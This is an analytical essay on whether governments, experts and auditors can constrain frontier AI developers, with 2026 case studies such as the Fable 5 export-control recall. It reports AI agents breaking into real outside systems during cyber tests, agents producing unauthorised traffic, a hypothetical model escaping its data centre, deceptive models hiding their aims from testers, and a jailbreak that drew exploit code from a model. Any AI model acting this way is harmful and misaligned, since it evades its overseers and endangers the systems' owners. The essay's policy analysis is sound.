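# Whether external oversight and expert pressure can constrain frontier AI developers

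## What would it mean for outsiders to constrain a frontier AI developer?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Few companies do this, because training such a model takes enormous computing power. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, covers nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) on the American side; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China; and Mistral in France.

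Managers at these companies make several decisions that outsiders might want to influence. They decide how large a model to train and which skills to emphasize, how their own staff may use the model, and when and to whom to release it. They also decide how much to devote to safety in salaries, computing time and weeks of testing.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff use the model for work such as writing code or designing experiments, often in a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. Customers, journalists and rivals can test a released model themselves, but they learn only what the company chooses to disclose about an internal one.

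External deployment, the release of a model to customers, partners or the public, comes in degrees. A company can sell access through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. If it instead publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and the company can no longer withdraw it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. If that gap persists, a government that blocks the release of one closed model gains only some months before people can download something comparable, unless it can also restrict the developers who publish weights.

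Most large American developers have set out how they plan to make these decisions in a safety framework, the developer's own published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given threshold. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. The reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

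### When influence counts as constraint

An outsider constrains a developer by influencing it to make a decision that involves a sacrifice and that it would not otherwise have made. Testing for this means asking what the developer would have done without the influence, what it gave up by changing course, and whether the change lasted after attention moved elsewhere.

Much of what passes for oversight fails this test. A company that hires biologists to find holes in its filters and then patches them may make the world safer, but nobody forced it to act. Changes of wording also fail, such as relabeling a launch as a "research preview" while selling to the same customers on the same day. The question about duration matters because promises in this industry have not been firm. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges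 to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds, some of them by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

Calder, an invented company, plans to release a model on 1 March. In February, government testers find that the model can break into the software that runs water-treatment plants, and officials ask Calder to wait. Calder releases the model on 1 June with a new filter. Internal emails show that a data centre was running late, so Calder could not have served customers before 18 May anyway. The officials therefore caused only two of the thirteen weeks of delay. At $30 million of lost sales a week, they cost the company about $60 million, though a newspaper might have counted all thirteen weeks and reported $390 million.

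The filter counts as a constraint if managers had rejected it in January because it slowed the model down, but not if engineers had already scheduled it. If it counts, its cost includes the revenue from every customer who leaves over the slower answers. In August Calder finishes a stronger model. If it gives this model to the testers before setting a launch date, the change has lasted. If it launches without doing so, the officials got only one short delay and one filter. Throughout the spring, Calder's researchers also kept using the first model to build the second, because nobody had asked them to stop.

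A developer that waited thirteen weeks to release a model could miss the entire period in which that model would have ranked first, which may matter more than the lost sales. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capability index for roughly a year after March 2023, but the longest lead since then lasted a little over three months.

In real cases, outsiders rarely have the company's internal emails to show whether pressure changed a decision. They can look for plans that predate the intervention, compare the company with rivals that faced no such pressure, and watch what it does when the pressure lifts, though none of this is conclusive. Oversight can also constrain a company without leaving a trace, when managers drop a plan because they expect a refusal. Outsiders therefore can't judge a regulator by counting its refusals, since one that never refuses anything may be very effective or quite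 useless.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) faces the same difficulty. It warns against treating the number of stops as a score and considers the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative. That measure comes close to the counterfactual question, though it leaves out cost.

Their subject is control, which they define as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or limit the action while there is still time, with accountability for failing to do so. Control in this sense is something a person or institution holds, while constraint is an effect on a developer, and either can exist without the other. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023. A newspaper has no authority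 over a developer but may still shame it into an expensive change.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to state publicly who inside can say no and who answers for saying yes; who outside checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer has to contain a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested (or an admission that nobody has). They think most laboratories would honestly have to answer that outsiders can only "ask, warn or publish". That seems right for evaluators but less so for governments, given the release restrictions of June 2026. They argue largely by analogy with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervisors, and concede that none of these proves their proposals would work. Three of the essay's authors also develop tools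 for the kind of decision review it recommends.

### Four channels

The most direct way to constrain a developer is to control the release of its models. A government can forbid or delay a launch, or limit who gets the model. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US government had both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to new models. To use this power well, officials must know what a model can do before the public has it, so they need access to the model and people able to test it. Controlling release lets a government keep a model off the market before any harm occurs, but gives it no control over how the company uses the model internally.

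Legal duties and liability mostly take effect after a breach or harm. Legislators can require a developer to publish a safety framework or report incidents, with fines for failure, and courts can award damages. But a regulator first has to learn of the breach, often from the company's own reports, and a plaintiff has to show that the product caused harm. Because penalties may come years later, their effect on today's decisions depends on how much managers fear them. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, note that the attorneys general modeled the suit on a consumer-protection case against Meta. Consumer law can be used without a new statute on frontier AI, but it is poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe.

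Experts and employees have no formal power over a developer, but it needs their work and support. A researcher can resign or refuse a project, and a respected scientist can withhold an endorsement or testify against the company. Employees know much of what goes on inside, while outside scientists depend on what the company publishes or lets them test. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, stayed, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite both as evidence that the alarm comes from people doing the work. Neither man could give the company orders, so this kind of pressure has to persuade others to act, such as recruits, customers, the board or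 legislators.

In an external audit, an outside party checks a developer's practices and claims against a standard. Auditors can withhold a clean report, but this hurts the developer only if a buyer, insurer or regulator insists on one. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists access, independence, resources and expertise among the requirements for external scrutiny, along with a "searching attitude", since a scrutineer who only runs standard tests will miss new dangers. The paper also observes that whoever grants the access can effectively veto the scrutiny.

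Outside auditing will soon be tested. Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The underlying accord dates from September, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the American approach as self-regulatory. Rosenbacke and colleagues would want more than an auditor. They point out that a bank supervisor is not paid by the bank, can escalate in known steps from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product. An evaluator who can only work on site and publish findings has neither that independence nor those powers.

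### The 2023 blueprint

Much of the current debate follows *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone predicting or detecting them. Safeguards on a released model can fail because users keep finding ways around them. Capabilities also spread through theft, imitation or the publication of weights. A rule that covers only the use of AI in particular settings, such as hospitals and power stations, would address none of these problems.

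Anderljung and colleagues proposed three measures. Experts and other interested parties would write safety standards and keep revising them. Regulators would gain visibility through disclosure, monitoring and whistleblower protection. Enforcement would range from fines to licensing, which could cover only release, as with medicines, or development as well. They doubted that licensing release alone would be enough for models capable of large-scale harm, because thieves could steal a model before launch, and a company may use it internally for months or never sell it. They also wanted to reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, and warned that it could burden current models more than their risks justify.

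*Frontier AI Regulation* had co-authors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In a plain-language summary with the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager call suspicion of industry bias "healthy" and list regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the companies they regulate, among their open questions. They expected the rules to apply to only a handful of companies, because the computing power for a frontier model would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

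Parts of the blueprint have since become law. Kwon and Casper describe reporting duties in the European Union, California and New York, all adopted or in force by the end of 2025. The paper's central judgement was that self-regulation would probably not be enough. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* described voluntary commitments as eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

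### The hopeful argument

The case for optimism about outside constraint is a chain of five claims:

1. Officials notice the dangers of advanced AI before serious harm occurs.
2. Experts tell them what the dangers are and what might reduce them.
3. Officials hold powers that they can use in time.
4. Developers comply, even when compliance is expensive.
5. Compliance reduces the risk.

Each of these claims is plausible. AI has improved over years and in public view, most people do not want AI to kill people, and governments already license aircraft and medicines. But all five claims have to hold at once. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33); at 90 per cent each, the figure would be 59 per cent. The claims are surely not independent, since a frightening incident would make officials attentive, give experts an audience and lead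 the legislature to grant new powers, all at around the same time. That improves the odds, but it means having to wait for such an incident.

The objection to the claim about attention is that governments tend to act after disasters, and a sudden jump in capability might leave no time to respond between the warning and the harm.

Information asymmetry counts against the claim about experts, because the developer knows what the overseer needs to know and employs many of the best-informed experts. Anderljung and colleagues feared that regulators without their own expertise would gradually be captured by the industry. Even insiders can be slow to recognise a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in May 2026 OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents under test, but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

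Critics say oversight powers are triggered by the wrong event, a model's release to the market, when the developer's most consequential use of it may be internal. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which overseers need information that only oversight could compel developers to disclose.

A developer that expects compliance to put it behind its rivals has an incentive to comply only on paper, reinterpret the rule or move the work elsewhere. The strength of this incentive depends partly on the alignment tax, which is the performance, time or money given up to make a model safe. The tax can be negative when a safety technique also improves the model.

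The last claim can be false even when all the others are true, because outsiders can constrain a developer by every part of the counterfactual test and still leave the public no safer. A developer might spend heavily to comply with a rule that requires the wrong test, and officials might become less watchful because a model passed it. Anderljung and colleagues raised a worse possibility, that heavy rules could slow research on reliability and safety.

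## Do officials pay attention before serious harm occurs?

In November 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people who feared an AI catastrophe usually assumed that society would overlook the danger until it was too late, or notice it and do very little. He called this the assumption of an inattentive humanity, and thought that year's events had already made it hard to believe.

By then an open letter had called for a pause in training larger models, and prominent AI scientists had signed a statement warning of extinction from AI. Congress had held a hearing on AI risk, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, and Britain had hosted an international summit. Barnett inferred that officials who reacted this strongly when AI had barely affected the economy would react more strongly once it became powerful, and that rules would grow stricter and broader as models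 improved.

He gave three reasons. First, people think ahead and often rely on well-informed experts. Second, AI capabilities would increase noticeably over years, which leaves time to watch individual models fail and study why. Third, people naturally care about not being killed by AI, so they don't need to be persuaded to.

Barnett also estimated a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would adopt, before 2035, safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models, where deception means that a model hides its aims from testers. He raised the estimate to 75 to 94 per cent if AI were to transform the world before 2035. The rules might require testers to put a model in a simulated environment, question it after disturbing its weights (he compared this to getting it drunk), or use a second model as a lie detector. He did not claim that any of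 these methods was foolproof, and he worried more about hasty, ill-informed rules than about having none.

### Fire alarms and forgotten incidents

Barnett was arguing partly against Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI catastrophe, who claimed in 2017 that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. When a fire alarm rings, people learn that there may be a fire and that everyone else has heard the alarm too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected no event to give people that shared knowledge about AI. Leading scientists had said they would believe general AI was close once they could see how to build it with their existing tools, or once their work stopped feeling difficult. By those criteria, they would be convinced only when it had nearly arrived.

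Barnett connected this claim to an older scenario of Yudkowsky's, in which a small team in a basement has a few insights and builds a program that improves itself within weeks or hours. Officials would have nothing to observe beforehand. Barnett thought this scenario was very unlikely by 2023, when the leading developers were large companies with famous products. One of his critics still saw about a 15 per cent chance that general AI would come from hobbyists or a small team. Another expected the final acceleration to take months, which might be too short a time to pass legislation, even after years of warning.

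Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the evaluation company Apollo Research, had made a different prediction in 2022, in which there are many visible incidents but they don't matter. A virus designed with AI kills about a thousand people, one model tries to escape from its data centre, and a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster and tries to recruit strangers for an experiment. People worry each time, but their attention fades within days, as it did after oil spills and cryptocurrency scams. Stefan Schubert, who had earlier named this expectation "sleepwalk bias", replied that the comparison was poor. People understand oil spills and don't expect each one to be worse than the last, whereas an AI incident would involve a poorly understood technology that becomes more powerful every year.

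Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, accepted that there would be rules but had doubts about their content. When Barnett asked which policies he still expected governments not to adopt, Habryka named any evaluation system that would still work on a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals (deceptive alignment). Another critic said that "deception" covers several behaviours, that each may need its own test, and that nobody yet had tools to catch the most dangerous kinds.

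### Did the attention arrive by itself?

Several readers objected that people in the AI safety community had worked for years to bring about the events of 2023, and that without this work Congress and the White House might have done much less. If so, Barnett had drawn the wrong lesson by advising the people behind that success to move on to other problems. His essay had credited the events mainly to recent advances in language models, based on their timing. He replied that he was not urging complacency, only asking people to reassess which problems still needed a concerted effort.

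Fears about extinction have had less influence in China, yet it had rules on recommendation algorithms in force by March 2022, finished rules on deepfakes later that year, and in 2023 required developers of generative AI to assess their training data and test their models' outputs. The European Union had also drafted its AI Act before many people took the risk of extinction seriously. So governments do regulate AI without pressure from the safety community. But China's testing standard concentrated on misbehaviour other than catastrophe, while some of the American order's main provisions seemed to come from people worried about catastrophe.

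The comparison isn't clean, since Chinese standards bodies had written in 2018 and 2019 about AI that threatens human life and algorithms that improve themselves. I still think it supports each side on one point, and that the critics' point is the more important. A government left to itself will probably regulate some aspect of AI, but the safety community seems to have affected whether the rules covered the gravest risks.

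### From Biden's order to Mythos Preview

Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended a policy that, according to News Times' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), had required companies to test models and share the safety results with the government before public release. For more than a year, federal rules loosened while capabilities grew, the opposite of what Barnett had described. A critic had warned him in 2023 that the trend might not continue smoothly and could even reverse.

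The administration changed course in 2026, after Anthropic demonstrated its model Claude Mythos Preview to senior White House officials. According to News Times, the demonstration raised concern that the government might need to test such models before their broad release. After months of internal argument, Trump signed an order in June asking developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for early review.

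This is good evidence for Barnett's second premise, that visible capabilities change minds. An administration that had promised to remove restrictions on AI reconsidered because of what a model could do, without a disaster forcing it to. But officials saw the model when they did because Anthropic voluntarily showed it to them. Another company might have said nothing until launch. Outsiders can see capabilities grow roughly to the extent that developers release models or talk about them. Incidents can be even harder to see, as OpenAI's engineers found with the unauthorised traffic from their agents.

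The episode also does not settle whether advocacy influenced the White House. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, called the June order a victory for the "safety contingent" and a mistake. But Republican voters were also growing uneasy about jobs and data centres, so the White House had electoral reasons to act.

### The break-ins and the bill

In the summer of 2026 developers began to disclose incidents much like the milder ones in Hobbhahn's scenario. During cybersecurity tests, their models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems. Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July and reported its fourth case in early September. In its assessment of the four cases that month, the company explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,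 Frame and colleagues, 2026) records further disclosures in September from Google and OpenAI, whose models had broken into or probed outside systems, including American and Australian government websites in OpenAI's case.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, already had a bill that would require the Energy Department to set up a programme for testing advanced AI. The programme would also evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control and a foreign adversary weaponising a system. In mid-September the senators wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, arguing that the break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about the havoc that AI agents could cause (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

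The incidents were probably not the only reason officials paid attention. Lau and colleagues say public attention in August centred on cybersecurity, and that wider fear of losing control of AI began in September, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic went viral. Solender also ties the burst of bipartisan activity to warnings from current and former employees. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the break-ins, but other lawmakers, who had not reacted to the first disclosure, may have been responding to Coxon.

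For a few days a new law looked possible. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a separate safety bill as early as the following week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft under negotiation that would give developers a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". On 29 September, the same reporters could not say whether senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold, 2026).

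The Hawley-Blumenthal bill never came to a vote, and several obstacles seem to have contributed. The House was about to leave for a recess of more than six weeks, and Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that it would not act on AI before leaving. Some House Democrats asked him to postpone the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). The House instead left early, McDaniel (2026) reported on 18 September in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*.

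Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that support in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, was split among rival proposals, none of which had a critical mass. The majority leader, John Thune, preferred a bill he was writing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. A House bill that required developers to publish safety frameworks had lost the support of some safety advocates and Democrats because it would also suspend state AI laws for three years. John Barrasso, who counts votes for the Senate Republicans, saw no solution that was ready for a vote.

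Above all, President Trump opposed further guardrails. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, who already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Johnson was more moderate. He thought the talk of extinction was overstated and that companies could slow themselves down if they wished, and he feared that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China.

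Johnson and Trump had heard the warnings and rejected them, so they were paying attention, even if their arguments were poor. Barnett and his critics had argued mostly about whether officials would notice, and less about whether some would notice and disagree. Roll Call also found some inattention. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September.

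The events of September 2026 fit Yudkowsky's claim better than they fit the basement picture. Within two days, one official told the country that the danger was a hoax, and two others wrote that it could no longer be doubted. An event that people interpret so differently is not a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, because it leaves every legislator unsure whether colleagues will follow.

Hobbhahn's scenario was less accurate, because incidents in which nobody died held the Senate's interest for far longer than a few days. On 30 September, two months after Anthropic's first disclosure, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on the break-ins, and Hobbhahn testified. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he recommended embedding evaluators with developers during training and internal use. He also wanted developers to preserve agents'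 "chain of thought", the written reasoning that lets a human follow what a model is doing.

The hearing also supports Barnett's claim that officials consult experts, since the other witnesses included the president of the evaluator METR, a law professor and a security executive. But the parties remained divided, with most Republicans on the panel returning to the subject of competition with China and Democrats asking for mandatory standards. Blumenthal was still urging colleagues to support the bill.

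The day before, Senator Mark Warner had asked the Senate to pass a different measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). The heads of six companies signed the White House's voluntary accord that same day.

### Bills that were already waiting

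Some AI legislation had advanced further before the September alarm. The House Science Committee approved ten AI bills on 25 June (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills*, 2026). One, which would create a national resource for AI research, passed 29 to 0.

The House Science Committee's record of the session shows members attending to quite specific dangers. They amended a bill on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, so that the centre would assess trends in AI that carries out AI research autonomously. They also passed an amendment on research into how models work internally. But the Republican Jay Obernolte withdrew a proposal to raise the centre's authorised funding to $100 million, and another to let it hire enough technical experts.

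Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. One would have required advanced AI developers to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits. Lack of floor time cannot be the whole explanation, because the Associated Press reported that same week that the House had passed a bill on data centres' electricity costs, and higher electricity costs are a harm voters can already see.

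### What voters want

Barnett's third premise, that people naturally care about safety, has the strongest support. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, while 12 per cent wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74 per cent), independents (56 per cent) and Republicans (61 per cent) wanted more regulation. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) found distrust of large technology companies across party lines.

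Public support for AI regulation persists when pollsters ask about particular measures. A Harvard and Harris survey reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) found that 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that large majorities supported making companies meet independent safety benchmarks. Earlier that year, 71 per cent of Republican voters polled for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said that the law should require independent security testing. An advocacy group's poll deserves some caution, but this one agrees with the others.

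People can care about AI without basing their vote on it. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, though still behind inflation and the economy. When a critic proposed forecasting how many Americans would call AI the most important issue in 2028, Barnett answered that even a figure below 10 per cent would not necessarily mean weak or badly designed rules. Governments regulate many technical subjects that few voters rank first. But when the president opposes regulation, legislators need a reason to defy him, and a secondary concern among voters is a weak reason.

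Voters may also not know whom to reward. In a September survey by the polling centre AP-NORC, 64 per cent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) noted that they had little confidence in either party to manage it. In the same survey, eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). A voter who wants this but trusts neither party has no obvious way to vote for it.

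### The delay between attention and action

Measured in days, officials have been fairly quick to talk about AI and slow to bind anyone.

| What officials could see | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Biden signs his executive order, 30 October 2023 | 11 months |
| Anthropic first discloses break-ins, 30 July 2026 | Axios reports Hawley and Blumenthal's request for a vote, 15 September | 47 days |
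| The same disclosure | Six companies sign a voluntary accord, 29 September | 61 days |
| The same disclosure | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing, 30 September | 62 days |
| The same disclosure | Congress passes a law on frontier AI safety | None after 128 days (5 December) |
| A House committee approves ten AI bills, 25 June 2026 | The House votes on them | None after 84 days (17 September) |

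A period of 128 days is not long for Congress, and an election took up part of it. The three frontier AI bills pending in early December may still pass. Some states have moved faster. In early September, California set up frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors, although legislators had started work on them before that month's alarm.

The comparison with the technology matters more. If open-weight models still trail closed ones by the four months that Epoch AI estimated, anyone could be able to download models with the abilities that alarmed senators in the summer at about the time Congress returned to the subject. Solender observes that cross-party lawmaking now tends to revive after crises, and points to the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws that followed the pandemic and the Capitol attack of 2021. The connection is loose, since the infrastructure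 law, for example, was hardly a response to the Capitol attack. If the pattern is real, though, it suggests that the break-ins were too mild to produce a law.

Barnett's forecast has eight years left, and nothing so far rules it out. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would come close to fulfilling it, since testers can hardly judge the risk of losing control of a model without checking whether it is deceiving them. Barnett forecast sensible requirements, while Habryka doubted that governments would impose robust ones. Both could be right, because Congress could require every test on Barnett's list and a sufficiently deceptive model could still pass them all.

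## Can a government stop or delay the release of a model?

In June 2026, the executive branch took two of the most capable AI models off the market and slowed the launch of a third. It did so within four weeks of an executive order that created no power to license AI models. Congress passed no law on frontier AI that summer.

### A review that developers could decline

In late May the White House invited AI executives to watch President Trump sign an earlier version of the order, then cancelled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, David Sacks (formerly the administration's chief adviser on AI) and others. Trump explained that he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90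 days. The version he signed on 2 June cut this to 30.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials devise a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before sending it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. These partners are the first outside customers to get the model, and the public launch may come later still.

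Only cyber capability triggers the review. A model that was unusually good at designing biological viruses, or at hiding its aims from testers, would not be reviewed unless it was also good at hacking.

Section 3 of the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Section 5 preserves any authority that departments already have by law. Trump therefore gave officials no new power to block a release but left any existing power in place, and the Commerce Department believed it had such a power.

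People immediately disagreed about whether the order was really voluntary. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who thought a voluntary order did "almost nothing" to protect Americans, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called the voluntarism a "continuing fiction". Ten days later, Thierer's view seemed more accurate.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong filters against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems, through Project Glasswing.

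According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. The letter barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone.

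The reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found that a certain kind of prompt made Fable 5 identify vulnerabilities in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary about it, according to Wheatley (2026) in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*.

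Sacks and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. Sacks wrote that the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

### Is using a model an export?

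Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security sends to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The bureau does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments, so the requirement takes effect at once. The bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the June letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

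Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions the department relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

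Neither provision fits well. The regulation concerns a list of countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of allies. A larger difficulty is that people who use Fable 5 never receive the model itself. They send a prompt over the internet and get an answer back, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The bureau itself had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

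Commerce could reply that access to a model's answers might amount to access to the technology, because a rival can put a huge number of questions to the model and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* anticipates this reply and argues that it would probably fail. Programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct human-readable source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner the machine-readable version as an export. Another theory, from Rozenshtein, is that some individual answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, are themselves controlled technology. That might justify blocking those answers, but it is a weak ground for blocking all of them.

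Rozenshtein considered the authority at least plausible, and it would be risky for a company to assume the government lacked it. Under the 2018 act, a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The act also exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution. A company can usually ask the bureau's under secretary to reconsider, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the under secretary's superior, had signed this letter.

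Anthropic complied under protest and negotiated, while Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce dropped the controls a week later, which left a court little reason to decide whether they had been lawful.

### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, a source told Reuters, whose report DW carried. The administration did not say how it had vetted them. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day after a 19-day absence.

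In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes its side of the settlement. The company trained a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often than before. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

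The shutdown was a constraint by the counterfactual test. Anthropic was selling Fable 5 and said publicly that it wanted to continue, so the government caused all 19 days of the outage. The classifier was probably a constraint too, since Anthropic regarded the behaviour it blocks as routine defensive work and would have had little reason to annoy programmers by blocking it. The commitments are harder to judge, because Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years and describes them as a mixture of that existing work and new proposals.

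It is less clear that the recall made anyone safer. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's exercise, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used one of those instead. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with a recall justified by weak safeguards, but Anthropic is the only public source for it.

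Some evidence suggests that officials had more to worry about than one report from Amazon. On the day of the launch, Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models at Britain's AI Security Institute, announced that his group had got Fable 5 to give malicious answers within a few hours. After two more days of work, the group could sometimes get it to carry out several harmful steps in a row. Wheatley could not establish whether this influenced Washington.

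### GPT-5.6

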